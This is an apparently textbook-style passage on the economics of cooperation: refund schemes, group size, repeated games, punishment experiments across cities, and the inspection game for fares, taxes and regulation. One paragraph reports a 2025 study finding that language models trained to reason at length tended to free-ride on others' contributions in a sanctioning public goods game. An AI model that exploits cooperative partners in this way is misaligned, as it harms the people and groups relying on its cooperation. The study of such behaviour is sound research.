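In the pump example, the refund removes the poor equilibrium, in which each household gives with probability 0.29. A household that sees a small chance of each of the others giving should now give too. It loses nothing if too few others give, and two other gifts, which would make its own gift decisive, are much likelier than three. The better equilibrium barely improves. Each household gives with probability 0.73 instead of 0.71, and the chance of getting the pump rises from 86% to 87%. If three others give, a household's own gift still costs it 2 and adds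 nothing, so it is as tempted as before to leave the job to them.

The refund also doesn't rule out the equilibrium in which nobody gives. If a household is certain that the other four will keep their money, it gains nothing by offering its own, since it would only get the gift back. A collector could remove this equilibrium by paying a small bonus on top of the refund, so that a lone giver would profit if the collection failed, but someone would have to fund the bonus.

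Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, reached a more hopeful result by letting people offer any amount, again with a refund if the total falls short. Suppose a streetlight costs 100 and is worth 60 to each of two neighbours. Any two offers that total exactly 100 are an equilibrium, as long as neither neighbour pays more than 60. It is also an equilibrium for both to offer nothing, since either neighbour would then have to pay the full 100 for something worth 60 to him.

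Bagnoli and Lipman argued that sensible people would not get stuck offering nothing. A neighbour who offers 60 or more can never gain and may lose, so a lower offer is always at least as good and sometimes better. If each neighbour therefore expects the other to offer less than 60, he knows that his own offer of 40 or less is sure to fail. He may as well offer more than 40, since he gets the money back if the total is still too small. Once both offers lie between 40 and 60, any shortfall is small enough for either neighbour to gain by making it up. Only offers that add up to exactly 100 remain. Bagnoli and Lipman proved that a group of any size also gets the streetlight, without taxes or coercion, when it is worth more to the group than it costs.

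This apparent solution to the free-rider problem depends on two strong conditions. Everyone must know what the streetlight is worth to everyone else, which is the information Clarke's tax is meant to reveal. Bagnoli and Lipman acknowledged that people without this information may offer too little, weighing a smaller payment against a greater risk that the collection fails, but they expected small gaps in knowledge to do little harm.

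The other condition is that the good comes in one piece. Suppose the two neighbours could have two streetlights. The first costs 100 and is worth 100 to each of them, and the second costs another 130 and is worth 70 to each. Two lights are efficient, since the second adds 140 in value for 130. But if the collector buys as many lights as the money covers, at least one neighbour must give 115 or more to fund both. He can cut his gift by 100 and lose only the second light, which is worth 70 to him. Bagnoli and Lipman proposed collecting for one light at a time, so that a small cut in someone's offer can again lose the group a whole light. A flood barrier that can be any height has no such steps, so each giver can trim his gift and the barrier will be only slightly lower.

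### Does group size work as predicted?

Most experiments on group size use the volunteer's dilemma, which predicts that as groups grow, each person volunteers less often and groups without any volunteer become more common. The experiments contradict the second prediction. In *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) found that people volunteered less often in larger groups, but groups without any volunteer became rarer.

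Kopányi-Peuker tested much larger groups. She had 648 people in Amsterdam and Valencia play the game once for real money, with a benefit of 10 euros and a cost of either 5 or 8. The table shows the results for the lower cost beside the rates in the mixed equilibrium.

| Group size | People who volunteered | Equilibrium rate | Groups with a volunteer | Equilibrium rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31% | 29% | 67% of 33 groups | 65% |
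| 15 | 20% | 5% | all 6 groups | 52% |
| 39 | 23% | 2% | the only group | 51% |
| 103 | 21% | 0.7% | the only group | 50% |

The theory predicts behavior well in groups of three and badly at all the other sizes. There was only one group at each of the two largest sizes, so the last two columns are weak evidence by themselves, but the individual rates are based on many separate decisions. At the higher cost, 20% volunteered in groups of three and 18% in the largest group, and only 41% of the groups of three had a volunteer. Large groups succeeded but wasted money. In the group of 103, about 22 people each paid 5 euros for something that one of them could have provided. Even so, the group earned about 90% of what it could have earned with a single volunteer, compared with about half in the mixed equilibrium.

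People do not always do better when they can wait to see whether someone else volunteers. Kopányi-Peuker describes an experiment by Babcock and colleagues in which groups of three had two minutes for one member to volunteer. About 84% of the groups found a volunteer, but in roughly two thirds of those cases the person volunteered only in the last moments.

Goeree and Holt explain the results for large groups by assuming that people usually, but not always, choose what pays them best. They may misjudge the odds, or have motives that the payoffs leave out. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, take the amount of randomness in people's choices estimated from the laboratory data. They show that if cost is a quarter of benefit, as in the example above, the volunteering rate never drops below about one in ten, however large the group. In a group of a hundred,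 somebody is then almost sure to act. The explanation fits the data well, but "randomness" covers everything from careless clicking to a sense of duty.

A field experiment suggests that people volunteer out of something more like duty. Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025), in *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, hired more than 2,000 people on a German online job site to check forum comments for hate speech. Each worker could then volunteer to check a second batch, and if anyone in the team did so, every member got a bonus of 0.90 euros. Between 51% and 55% volunteered, whether the team had 3, 30 or 300 members, so in teams of 300 roughly 150 people volunteered when one was enough. About 93% of the workers could recall the size of their team correctly.

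Team size did matter in a further experiment, in which the researchers made clear that the extra work had no use beyond the bonus. In the main experiment, workers who thought a teammate was more likely to volunteer were also more willing to volunteer themselves, although the volunteer's dilemma predicts that a worker who expects a teammate to volunteer will stay out. Hillenbrand and colleagues suggest that these workers did not want to look selfish, either to their employer or to themselves.

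## Can a group keep contributions up without an outside inspector?

The owners of Hume's meadow would meet again every year, and most people who share something also deal with each other repeatedly. A member who keeps his money this year may lose the others' contributions next year. That can make contributing worthwhile for him, even if no outsider ever checks.

### The threat to stop giving

Suppose the group plays the four-person game repeatedly, with 20 tokens each and a return of 0.4 per token, and that after each round there is a probability d that another follows. Every member gives all 20 tokens as long as everybody has always done so, and gives nothing ever again once somebody has not. Game theorists call this rule a *grim trigger*.

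A member who keeps to the rule earns 32 in each round. If he keeps his tokens instead, he earns 44 in that round and 20 in every later one, because the others stop giving and he then has no reason to give either. He gains 12 at once and loses 12 in each later round, so defecting leaves him no better off if he expects at least one more round on average. If d is the probability that another round follows each one, the expected number of further rounds is d/(1 − d), which is 1 when d is 0.5.

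In the general game, a defector gains (1 − a) for each token he keeps, and the end of cooperation costs him (n × a − 1) per token in every later round. Full contribution is an equilibrium when

d ≥ (1 − a)/(a × (n − 1)).

The table shows this lowest value of d for different group sizes. In the middle column the return stays at 0.4, and in the last column it shrinks as the group grows.

| Group size | Lowest d, return fixed at 0.4 | Lowest d, contributions multiplied by 1.6 |
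|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.62 |

In theory, then, a large group can find it easier to cooperate than a small one, contrary to Olson. A hundred people who give everything have so much to lose that even a small chance of another round deters them from defecting. But this result requires that the other 99 stop giving when one person does, and that the defector expects them to. After a defection, all hundred would do better to forgive it and start again, and a member who foresees this has little to fear from defecting.

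Repetition makes cooperation possible but not certain. If everybody expects everybody else to give nothing in every round, nobody gains by giving, so giving nothing remains an equilibrium whatever the value of d. In *Mutual Monitoring in Teams*, Carpenter, Bowles and Gintis (2006) object to explaining teamwork by repetition partly because such games have many equilibria, most of them with little cooperation. They add that the threats that sustain cooperation are credible only if team members coordinate to an implausible degree.

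The threat fails, at least among selfish and rational players, when everyone knows which round is the last. Suppose there are ten rounds. In the tenth, everybody keeps his tokens because no later round remains in which the others could carry out the threat. In the ninth, a member knows that the others will give nothing in the tenth whatever he does, so he loses nothing by keeping his tokens then too. The same reasoning, called *backward induction*, applies to the eighth round and so on back to the first.

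The argument that cooperation unravels from the last round depends on each player being certain that the others are selfish and will reason the same way. A selfish member who thinks some of the others will give as long as people around them do may earn more by giving in the early rounds, to keep them contributing, and defecting near the end. The argument is also weaker for a group that can expel people. Fehr and Gächter cite a model by Hirshleifer and Rasmusen in which selfish players can cooperate until the second-to-last round, because ostracising a defector is in their own interest.

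The other weakness is that members may have too little information. If they see only the total, a drop from 80 to 60 shows that somebody gave nothing, but not who. The grim trigger can still work, though it hurts the three who gave just as much as the one who didn't. Cooperation is harder to sustain when a low total can have an innocent cause. Suppose each member's payment has a 5% chance of failing in each round, leaving the money in the member's account. At least one payment then fails in about 19% of rounds, so the group stops cooperating after five rounds or so even if everyone is honest. Because cooperation won't last anyway, members also have less to lose by cheating, and the lowest value of d needed to sustain cooperation rises from 0.5 to 0.61. In a group of a hundred, at least one payment would fail in 99% of rounds.

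A milder rule, such as stopping for three rounds and then resuming, wastes less when nobody has cheated but also deters less. Wang and Zudenkova study a version of this problem in which a member sometimes cannot contribute and only that member knows it, and they work out when a group can still sustain cooperation.

### What people give when nothing forces them

Theory predicts that selfish players will give nothing from the start in experiments with a known last round. Fehr and Gächter summarise a survey of 12 such experiments, in which people gave between 40% and 60% of their tokens on average in the first rounds. Behaviour came close to this prediction only by the last round, when 73% of the 1,042 participants gave nothing and many of the others gave almost nothing.

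How much people give also depends on the return to each member, although in the theory for selfish players the return makes no difference as long as it stays below 1. In *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, Isaac and Walker (1988) separated the return from the number of people in the group, since the two usually change together. Larger groups contributed less when the return to each member fell as the group grew, but there was little sign that group size alone reduced contributions.

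Isaac et al. later used groups of 4 to 100 people in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*. *Group Size, Coordination, and the Effectiveness of the Punishment Mechanism* reports that, in those experiments, groups of 40 and 100 came closer to the efficient outcome than groups of 4 and 10 at a return of 0.3 per token, while size made no significant difference at a return of 0.75. In *Cooperation in Small Groups*, Nosenzo, Quercia and Sefton (2013) found that groups of eight gave more than groups of four at a low return but less at a high return.

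One plausible reason for the result at low returns is that a contribution does more good in a larger group. At a return of 0.3, a token produces 1.2 tokens in total for a group of four and 30 for a group of a hundred, at the same cost to the giver. Anyone who cares at all about the others therefore has a much stronger reason to give in the larger group.

The decline in contributions doesn't seem to come from participants learning that free riding pays. Andreoni tested this explanation in 1988 by unexpectedly restarting the game, and contributions recovered. People who had just learned that lesson would have had no reason to start giving again. Andreoni later attributed the decline to "frustrated attempts at kindness".

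### Conditional cooperators

To find out whether people give because others do, we need to know how the same person would respond to different behaviour by the others. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, asked 44 students in Zurich directly, using the four-person game described above. Each student first chose an ordinary contribution, then filled in a 21-row table stating how much they would give if the other three gave an average of 0 tokens, 1 token, and so on up to 20.

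The students had reason to take both answers seriously because either could decide their earnings. A die roll picked one member of each group whose table would count, while the other three made their ordinary contributions. If those three had given 4, 6 and 8, the average was 6, so the fourth member gave the amount written in the row for 6 of their table. The group played only once, so nobody could give in order to encourage others later, and a selfish student should have written 0 in every row.

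Thirteen of the 44 did so. Twenty-two, or half, were *conditional cooperators*, who gave more when the others gave more. Only four of them matched the others exactly, and most of the rest gave somewhat less than the others. Six students gave more as the others' average rose to about 10 tokens, and less beyond that. The remaining three fitted none of these patterns.

Fischbacher and colleagues suggested that such a mix of people would explain the decline. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, tested this with 140 students who filled in the table and played ten ordinary rounds, in new groups each round. Before seeing each round's result, they estimated what the others would give and earned a little extra for accuracy. This time 55% were conditional cooperators and 23% were free riders. Contributions fell in all six sessions.

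Contributions may decline because free riders lead others to give less, because people grow more pessimistic as the game goes on, or because conditional cooperators give slightly less than they expect from others. Fischbacher and Gächter used simulations to separate these explanations. They first estimated how people formed their expectations, and found that a person's new estimate of what others would give was roughly a weighted average of his previous estimate and what the others had just given. They then simulated players who followed this rule.

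When the artificial players contributed exactly what they expected others to contribute, contributions stayed near the starting level of 8 tokens, so pessimism alone doesn't explain the decline. When the players instead followed the students' actual tables, contributions fell much as they had in the laboratory. They also fell when every player followed the average of all the students' tables, so that no player was a pure free rider.

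In the average table, a person gives 0.96 tokens plus 0.425 tokens for every token that the others give on average. If everybody follows this rule, starts at 8 and expects the others to repeat their last contribution, contributions fall to 4.4, then 2.8, then 2.1, and settle at about 1.7. Real contributions fell more slowly, because people adjusted their expectations only part of the way each time and gave more in actual play than their tables implied.

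Fischbacher and Gächter conclude that free riders only speed up a decline in contributions that would happen even without them. In a group that relies on good will, nearly everybody may therefore end up giving nothing, although most members would prefer to cooperate. The participants were anonymous students. They had all correctly answered ten questions about how the game worked, so confusion is unlikely to explain the result.

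In this game, a conditional cooperator who meets a free rider can respond only by giving less. That also hurts the other cooperators, who then give less too.

### Paying to punish free riders

In half of the rounds in Fehr and Gächter's experiment, the four group members saw what each of the others had contributed and could then assign up to ten points to any of them individually. Each point reduced the recipient's earnings from that round by 10%. The member assigning the points paid 1 token for one point, 2 for two, 4 for three, and so on up to 30 for ten.

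Suppose three members give 20 tokens each and the fourth gives nothing and earns 44. If each of the three spends one token to assign him a punishment point, he loses 30% of his earnings and ends up with 30.8, which is less than the 32 he would have had by giving 20 too. But a selfish member would not spend the token, because the round is over and he gains nothing by punishing. If all the players are selfish and know it, nobody punishes, so nobody fears punishment, and nobody contributes, whether or not punishment is possible.

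The experimenters took care to rule out selfish reasons for punishing. They announced that there would be exactly ten rounds. In some sessions they reshuffled the groups every round, so that a punisher was very unlikely to meet the same person again, and in two extra sessions they made sure that no two people met twice. In the sessions where groups stayed together, they listed the others' contributions in random order each time, so nobody could build a reputation. The table gives the average contribution out of 20.

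| | All ten rounds, no punishment | All ten rounds, punishment | Last round, no punishment | Last round, punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New groups every round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Same group throughout | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

In groups that stayed together, 82.5% of the members contributed everything in the last round with punishment, whereas 53% of the same people contributed nothing in the last round without it. In groups that played without punishment first, contributions jumped as soon as the experimenters introduced it, before anyone could have been punished. The participants evidently expected others to be angry enough to pay to punish low contributors.

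The further a member's contribution fell below the average of the others, the more punishment points he received. In stable groups, a member who gave 14 to 20 tokens less than the others received 6.8 points on average, which removed about two thirds of his earnings. Of the members of these groups who had held something back and received points, 89% gave more in the next round, by 4.6 tokens on average. People still punished others in the last round, when doing so could no longer influence anyone they would play with.

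Fehr and Gächter attribute this to anger. They asked 33 people who had not played to imagine meeting a group member who had given 2 tokens when the others had given 14, 16 and 18. They typically rated their annoyance 6 on a scale from 1 to 7. When the others had given 3, 5 and 7, the typical rating was 4.

Fehr and Gächter's result matters for repeated games because punishing one person, unlike a grim trigger, doesn't destroy cooperation among the rest. Large groups also weaken this kind of punishment less than one might expect. In a similar experiment, Carpenter and colleagues found that people did not punish less in larger teams. They punished more when shirking did the team more harm, even when punishing cost more than it could bring in. The researchers call this disposition *strong reciprocity*, a willingness to cooperate with those who follow a social norm and to pay to punish those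 who break it.

All of this assumes that members can see who gave what. If neighbours don't know which household skipped its payment, they can't direct their anger at it.

### When people punish the generous

Free riders can assign punishment points too. Fehr and Gächter had noticed that a few points went to people who had given more than average. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, found that such punishment was common in some places.

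In 16 cities, 1,120 students took part in the same experiment. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds without punishment and ten with it, and each token spent on punishment took three tokens from the recipient. The table shows average contributions in eight of the cities.

| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
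| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Students in Boston and Muscat contributed about the same amount when they could not punish each other. When they could, contributions rose to nearly the maximum in Boston but did not change in Muscat. Punishment raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities studied and made no significant difference in the other five.

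Students in every city punished people who gave less than they did, and to a fairly similar extent. The cities differed much more in what Herrmann and colleagues call *antisocial punishment*, aimed at people who gave as much as the punisher or more. Students in Boston, Melbourne and Nottingham did very little of this, but in cities such as Muscat and Athens they punished generous contributors about as much as free riders. The more antisocial punishment there was in a city, the less its students contributed, with a rank correlation of −0.90.

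Revenge is the most obvious motive. Participants did not learn who had punished them, but a free rider could guess that it was one of the high contributors, and students who had just lost tokens punished generous people more in the next round. Revenge can't be the only motive, and Herrmann and colleagues list others, such as a wish to come out ahead of others or irritation with do-gooders who make the rest look bad. Whatever the motive, punishing high contributors weakens the incentive to give, because someone who is punished for giving too little and expects further punishment for giving a lot has no safe choice.

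Herrmann and colleagues then compared the countries on two measures that might explain the pattern: survey answers on whether tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging are ever justified, and an index of how far people trust the police, the courts and contracts. Antisocial punishment was harsher where people were more tolerant of cheating and where the rule of law was weaker. With only 16 groups of students, who also differ in many other ways, this can't show that weak courts cause people to punish the generous. But informal punishment worked worst in the countries with a weak rule of law, which counts against the idea that it fills the gap where the state is weak.

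### Choosing to live with punishment

In these experiments the researchers decided who could punish, but if sanctions make people better off, people should choose them. Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach tested this in *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (2006) with seven groups of 12 people over 30 rounds. At the start of every round, each person chose between two communities. In one, members could only contribute. In the other, they could also spend tokens after contributing to reward or punish one another. Each token spent either gave another member one token or took three away. Each community multiplied its own contributions by 1.6 and divided them among its own members.

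By the last round, 93% of participants had chosen the community with sanctions. Its members gave an average of 19.3 of their 20 tokens and earned 51.4, while members of the other community gave 3.2 and earned 41.9. Everyone also received 20 extra tokens each round, so members would each earn 40 if nobody gave anything. The sanctioning community came very close to the best possible result, which was 52 each if everyone gave everything and nobody spent anything on sanctions.

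The original experiment had only 84 participants, so Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues repeated it with 1,008 people in seven European cities, using the original software and instructions (*The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*). They counted a result as a replication only if, in the last round, the community with sanctions had attracted at least three quarters of the participants and a majority in most groups, and its members gave and earned significantly more than members of the other community. Five cities met every condition. In Oxford only 64% chose sanctions, and they earned hardly more than the others (42.6 against 41.3). In Warsaw 83% chose sanctions, but the difference in earnings was not statistically significant.

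Part of the advantage may come from who joins. People who like to cooperate have good reason to move to the community with sanctions, and they would probably have given more anywhere. The experiment shows that such a community can attract and keep members, but it doesn't measure how much of its success is due to the sanctions. The replication was also limited to seven European cities. Lo Iacono and colleagues dropped planned sessions in New York, Santiago and Abu Dhabi because of the pandemic.

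Researchers have started testing language models, the systems behind chatbots, in the same games. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that models trained to reason at length before answering tended to become free riders in a game where players could choose a community with sanctions. Some older models without this training sustained cooperation. One possible reason is that longer reasoning is more likely to arrive at the dominant strategy for a single round. Companies have since replaced the models tested, so the results are weak evidence of how current ones would play.

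### Does punishment leave the group better off?

In the 16-city experiment, each token spent on punishment reduces the group's total earnings by four tokens, one from the punisher and three from the recipient. Each extra token contributed raises the total by only 0.6, so the group needs about 6.7 extra tokens of contributions to make up for each token spent on punishment.

In the earlier example with Fehr and Gächter's prices, the three punishment points cost the free rider 13.2 tokens and the punishers 3, so the group lost 16.2. If he then gives all 20 tokens, the group gains 12 in every later round and recovers the loss by the second. If he gives only 4.6 more, the average increase in stable groups, the group gains 2.8 a round and needs six rounds to recover. A group does best when its members believe the threat of punishment and nobody has to carry it out, but they may have to see it carried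 out a few times first.

In the first round of Fehr and Gächter's experiment, groups that could punish earned about 40% less than groups that could not. With punishment, stable groups were ahead from the fourth round and reshuffled groups from the ninth. By the last round, punishment had raised earnings by about 20% in the stable groups and 10% in the reshuffled ones. Whether punishment raised earnings thus depended on when the experiment stopped, and other researchers using different designs found that punishment lowered earnings on balance.

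In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025), Alsobay, Rand and colleagues tested which features of the design matter. They varied 14 features at once, whereas earlier experimenters had usually varied one or two. These included the size of the group (2 to 20), the number of rounds (1 to 30), the return, the price of punishing and whether members could chat. They recruited 7,100 people online and ran 360 conditions, in pairs that were identical except that members could punish in only one of the two.

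In experiments by Alsobay and colleagues, punishment raised contributions from 73% to 80% of people's tokens in the first wave and from 74% to 82% in the second. But on average it reduced earnings. On a scale where 0 is what people earn if nobody gives and 1 is what they earn if everybody gives everything, earnings fell from 0.71 to 0.63 in the first wave and from 0.72 to 0.68 in the second, where the drop was just short of statistical significance.

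Higher contributions without punishment probably explain some of the difference from Fehr and Gächter, whose participants gave only 19% to 38% of their tokens under that condition. A group that already gives 73% has much less to gain from punishment, but each act of punishment costs just as much.

The averages also hide large differences between settings. In the second wave, where Alsobay and colleagues repeated each condition at least eight times, punishment cut the score from 0.72 to 0.40 in the worst case and raised it from 0.63 to 0.81 in the best. To find out why, they fitted a statistical model to the first wave and used it to predict earnings with punishment in 20 new settings. It explained 53% of the variation. They gave the same task to 53 researchers and 500 members of the public, none of whom did better than the model. The researchers, most of whom had signed up on a forecasting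 site for social scientists, were no more accurate than the public.

Whether members could chat was by far the most important feature. When Alsobay and colleagues scrambled it in the model's data, the model's errors grew by 60%. Scrambling the next most important feature, whether people's tokens started in the common fund or in their own accounts, increased errors by 18%. A group that can talk can agree on how much everybody should give and when to punish, which should mean fewer surprises and less revenge. Longer games made punishment more effective only if members could chat. This qualifies the lesson from Fehr and Gächter's stable groups, which succeeded over ten rounds without talking.

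Letting members reward one another, as Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach's sanctioning community did, also helped. Longer games tended to help less when members could see what the others had earned. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that members may become discouraged when they see free riders, or cooperators who leave the punishing to others, earning more than they do.

The price of punishing and the damage it does, which earlier experimenters had studied most, hardly improved the predictions. By the arithmetic above, damage matters a good deal, since a punishment point that does no harm deters nobody and a very harmful one is expensive for the group. The two effects may roughly cancel out over the range Alsobay and colleagues tested, where a coin spent on punishment took one to four coins from the recipient. They also acknowledge that their model may have picked up chance features of the first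 wave instead of a general pattern.

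## What happens in equilibrium when an inspector faces a possible violator?

In the punishment experiments, the researchers told every member what the others had given. Outside the laboratory, someone usually has to spend time or money to find out who has followed the rules. The inspection game includes this cost and makes a single party responsible for checking.

### Why no pair of definite choices lasts

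The inspector and the inspectee choose without seeing each other's choice. The inspectee gains g from a violation. If the inspector checks, he always discovers the violation, and the inspectee loses p as a penalty. A check costs the inspector k whether or not he finds a violation, and he gains r if he finds one. The inspectee's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Inspector checks | Inspector does not check |
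|---|---|---|
| Inspectee violates | g − p, r − k | g, 0 |
| Inspectee complies | 0, −k | 0, 0 |

The game assumes that the penalty p is larger than the gain g and that the reward r is larger than the cost k. If the penalty were smaller than the gain, the inspectee would violate even if the inspector checked. If the reward were smaller than the cost, the inspector would never check, and the inspectee could violate without being caught.

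In *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, Rauhut and Junker (2009) used a theft game in which a thief gains 5, an inspection costs 5, and the inspector earns 10 for catching a thief. The penalty for a caught thief was 6 in some rounds and 25 in others. With the penalty at 6, if the inspectee doesn't steal and the inspector doesn't check, both get 0, but the inspectee could get 5 by stealing. If he steals, the inspector can get 5 instead of 0 by checking. If the inspector checks, the thief ends up with −1 and would have done better not to steal. If he doesn't steal, the inspector loses 5 by checking and would do better to stay away. In every cell, one of the two would gain by switching, as with the driver and the police.

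### Each side's rate depends on the other's payoffs

Suppose the inspectee violates with probability x. An inspector who checks pays k every time and earns r with probability x, so he expects x × r − k. If he stays away, he gets 0. The two are equal when

x = k/r.

Now suppose the inspector checks with probability y. An inspectee who violates gains g every time and loses p with probability y, so he expects g − y × p. If he complies, he gets 0. The two are equal when

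y = g/p.

No other pair of rates is stable. If the violation rate were above k/r, the inspector would do best to check every time, and violating would then be a mistake. If it were below k/r, he would never check, and complying would be a mistake. In the volunteer's dilemma, all the players had the same payoffs, so we could use any player's indifference condition. Here the payoffs differ, and the violation rate x has to make the *inspector* indifferent, so it depends only on the inspector's payoffs. The inspection rate y likewise depends only on the inspectee's.

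| Theft game | Violation rate (k/r) | Inspection rate (g/p) |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty 6 | 5/10 = 0.50 | 5/6 = 0.83 |
| Penalty 25 | 5/10 = 0.50 | 5/25 = 0.20 |

If the penalty is four times as heavy, the inspector can check about a quarter as often, and the inspectee steals as much as before. Researchers dispute whether this result holds in more complex versions of the game.

At either penalty, a thief loses 5 on average for each theft, the same amount he gains from it, so he does no better than someone who never steals. The inspector also breaks even, because each check costs 5 and half of them earn 10. In Rauhut and Junker's experiment, the inspectees stole from each other, and the victim lost 10 each time. Neither the thief nor the inspector bears that loss, so it doesn't affect how often people steal or inspect. In equilibrium, each inspectee gains nothing on average from his own thefts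 and loses an average of 5 a round to theft by others.

### An employer and a worker

*Discretionary Sanctions and Rewards in the Repeated Inspection Game* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2016) starts from a workplace version of the game that Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole discussed in 1991. An employer pays a worker a wage of 20. Working costs the worker 15 in effort and earns the employer 60. If the worker shirks, both amounts are zero. An inspection costs the employer 8, and he can withhold the wage only if he inspects and finds the worker shirking. He may well guess from the day's takings that the worker did nothing, but he would need evidence to convince a court, and only an inspection provides it.

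| | Employer inspects | Employer does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Worker works | 5, 32 | 5, 40 |
| Worker shirks | 0, −8 | 20, −20 |

An employer and a worker who may shirk play the same game. Shirking saves the worker 15 in effort but risks his wage of 20, which the employer keeps if he catches the worker shirking. An inspection costs the employer 8. In equilibrium, the employer inspects with probability 15/20, or 0.75, and the worker shirks with probability 8/20, or 0.4.

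The worker then expects 5 whether he works or shirks. The employer expects 16 whether he inspects or not (without inspecting, he gets 40 with probability 0.6 and loses 20 with probability 0.4). Together they expect 21, but they would get 45 if the worker worked and the employer never inspected.

Most of the missing 24 comes from shirking. Each day of shirking loses 45, the revenue of 60 less the 15 of effort that the worker saves, so a shirking rate of 0.4 loses 18 a day on average. Inspecting on three days out of four costs the other 6. The wage doesn't affect the total because it only moves money from the employer to the worker. The employer bears the whole loss, since the worker would also have got 5 by working without inspections.

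The worker and employer cannot reach the combined payoff of 45, because a worker who is sure that nobody will check can get 20 by shirking instead of 5 by working. They also cannot settle on daily inspections. If the worker always worked in response, the employer would earn 32, twice his equilibrium payoff, but he would then stop inspecting to save the 8 that each inspection costs.

Neither rate depends on the revenue of 60. If the work were worth 120, the worker would still shirk 40% of the time, but shirking would cost 42 a day instead of 18. As in the contribution game, people ignore the part of the benefit that goes to others.

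Nosenzo and colleagues used a revenue of 40 and an inspection cost of 15 in their experiment. The predicted shirking rate is then 0.75 instead of 0.4, but the inspection rate is still 0.75. Dearer inspections do not make the employer inspect less, because his rate depends on the worker's effort and wage. They make the worker shirk more. On these numbers the employer would lose 10 a day on average and would do better to hire nobody. (The researchers added fixed sums to both players' payoffs to keep their earnings positive.)

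### Fares, taxes, treaties and drugs

The four payoffs vary by setting. The table shows one natural way to fill them in for tax auditing, fare evasion, pollution and arms control, which are among the applications von Stengel lists.

| Setting | Gain from violating (g) | Penalty (p) | Cost of checking (k) | Reward for a catch (r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public transport | Fare saved | Fine | Inspector's time | Fine |
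| Tax | Tax saved | Unpaid tax plus fine | Auditor's time | Unpaid tax plus fine |
| Pollution | Cost of cleaning up saved | Fine | Sampling and laboratory work | Harm that the agency can stop |
| Arms control | Advantage from a secret violation | Loss of that advantage, plus sanctions | Visits and instruments | Harm avoided by finding out |

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, applied the game to public transport in Munich. In equilibrium, the inspection rate is the fare divided by the fine, and the evasion rate is the cost of a check divided by the fine. If a ticket costs 3 euros, the fine is 60 and each check costs 1.20, the company checks one passenger in 20, and one passenger in 50 has no ticket. A higher fine does reduce evasion here, because the company keeps the fine and so gains more from each evader it catches.

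In equilibrium, the fines exactly cover the cost of the checks. But in 1997 Munich's treasurer complained, according to a local newspaper, that the inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus found that the actual inspection rate in Munich roughly matched the predicted one, so the loss was not just a result of checking too often. He suggested that habitual fare dodgers often recognise the inspectors in time to avoid them, and that passengers differ too much in when and how often they travel for the model to fit. Another possible reason is that many people buy a ticket because they think they should, which he set aside by assuming that passengers think only of money. If most passengers were honest, inspections would lose money because few people owed fines, and the city would have little reason to complain.

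Unlike a transport company, an arms-control inspector does not profit from a catch. In Avenhaus's treaty model, the inspector gets 0 if the state complies, loses something if he detects a violation, and loses more if he misses one. His reward for a catch, r, is the difference between the two losses, so the violation rate formula k/r still applies, where k is the cost of inspecting. Avenhaus leaves out this cost, which makes k/r zero, and the state does comply in his model as long as an inspection is likely enough to detect a violation.

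Inspections sometimes burden those who comply as well. *Cutting Corners or Saving Lives?* (2026) applies the game to drug companies and their US regulator, the Food and Drug Administration. A company can save the cost of compliance by cutting corners, but it risks a fine. For a compliant company, an inspection brings a subsidy but also imposes a cost, called friction. The effective penalty for cutting corners is therefore the fine plus the subsidy minus the friction. In equilibrium, the company is indifferent between complying and cutting corners, so the inspection rate times this penalty equals the cost of compliance. If compliance costs 5, the fine is 25 and there is neither friction nor a subsidy, the regulator inspects 20% of the time. If each inspection also costs a compliant company 5, the rate must rise to 25%, because the friction offsets part of the fine's deterrent effect.

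Tsebelis also applied the game to economic sanctions, with the country that might break a rule as the inspectee and the country that might punish it as the inspector. He argued that the same equilibrium holds even if the target moves first and the other country then decides whether to punish. That seems wrong if the punishing country can see the violation before it acts. If it is better off punishing a violation than ignoring it, it will punish, and a target that foresees this will comply. The mixed equilibrium requires the inspector to decide whether to inspect before knowing whether there is a violation.

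### What does it mean to steal half the time?

A violation rate of one half does not require thieves who toss coins. Game theorists have suggested several other readings of a mixed strategy.

Inspectors are the players most likely to randomise on purpose. Tsebelis treats a better weather forecast as a public good, but knowing where the patrol will be is valuable to a driver because the police want to keep it from him. An inspector needs to be unpredictable only to the inspectee, so he can draw names from a hat or fix the list a year in advance and keep it secret.

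This reading has two weaknesses. Few people seem to randomise in everyday life, and an indifferent player has no reason to choose the exact probability the equilibrium requires. In the theft game with the higher penalty, for example, an inspector would earn just as much by checking 30% of the time as by checking 20%, as long as the inspectee went on stealing half the time.

The rates can also be shares of a population, such as the share of passengers who travel without a ticket. An inspector who meets one inspectee at random faces the same odds either way. Osborne and Rubinstein (2001), in *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, describe such an equilibrium as a steady state and allow that the probabilities may exist only in the players' beliefs about one another.

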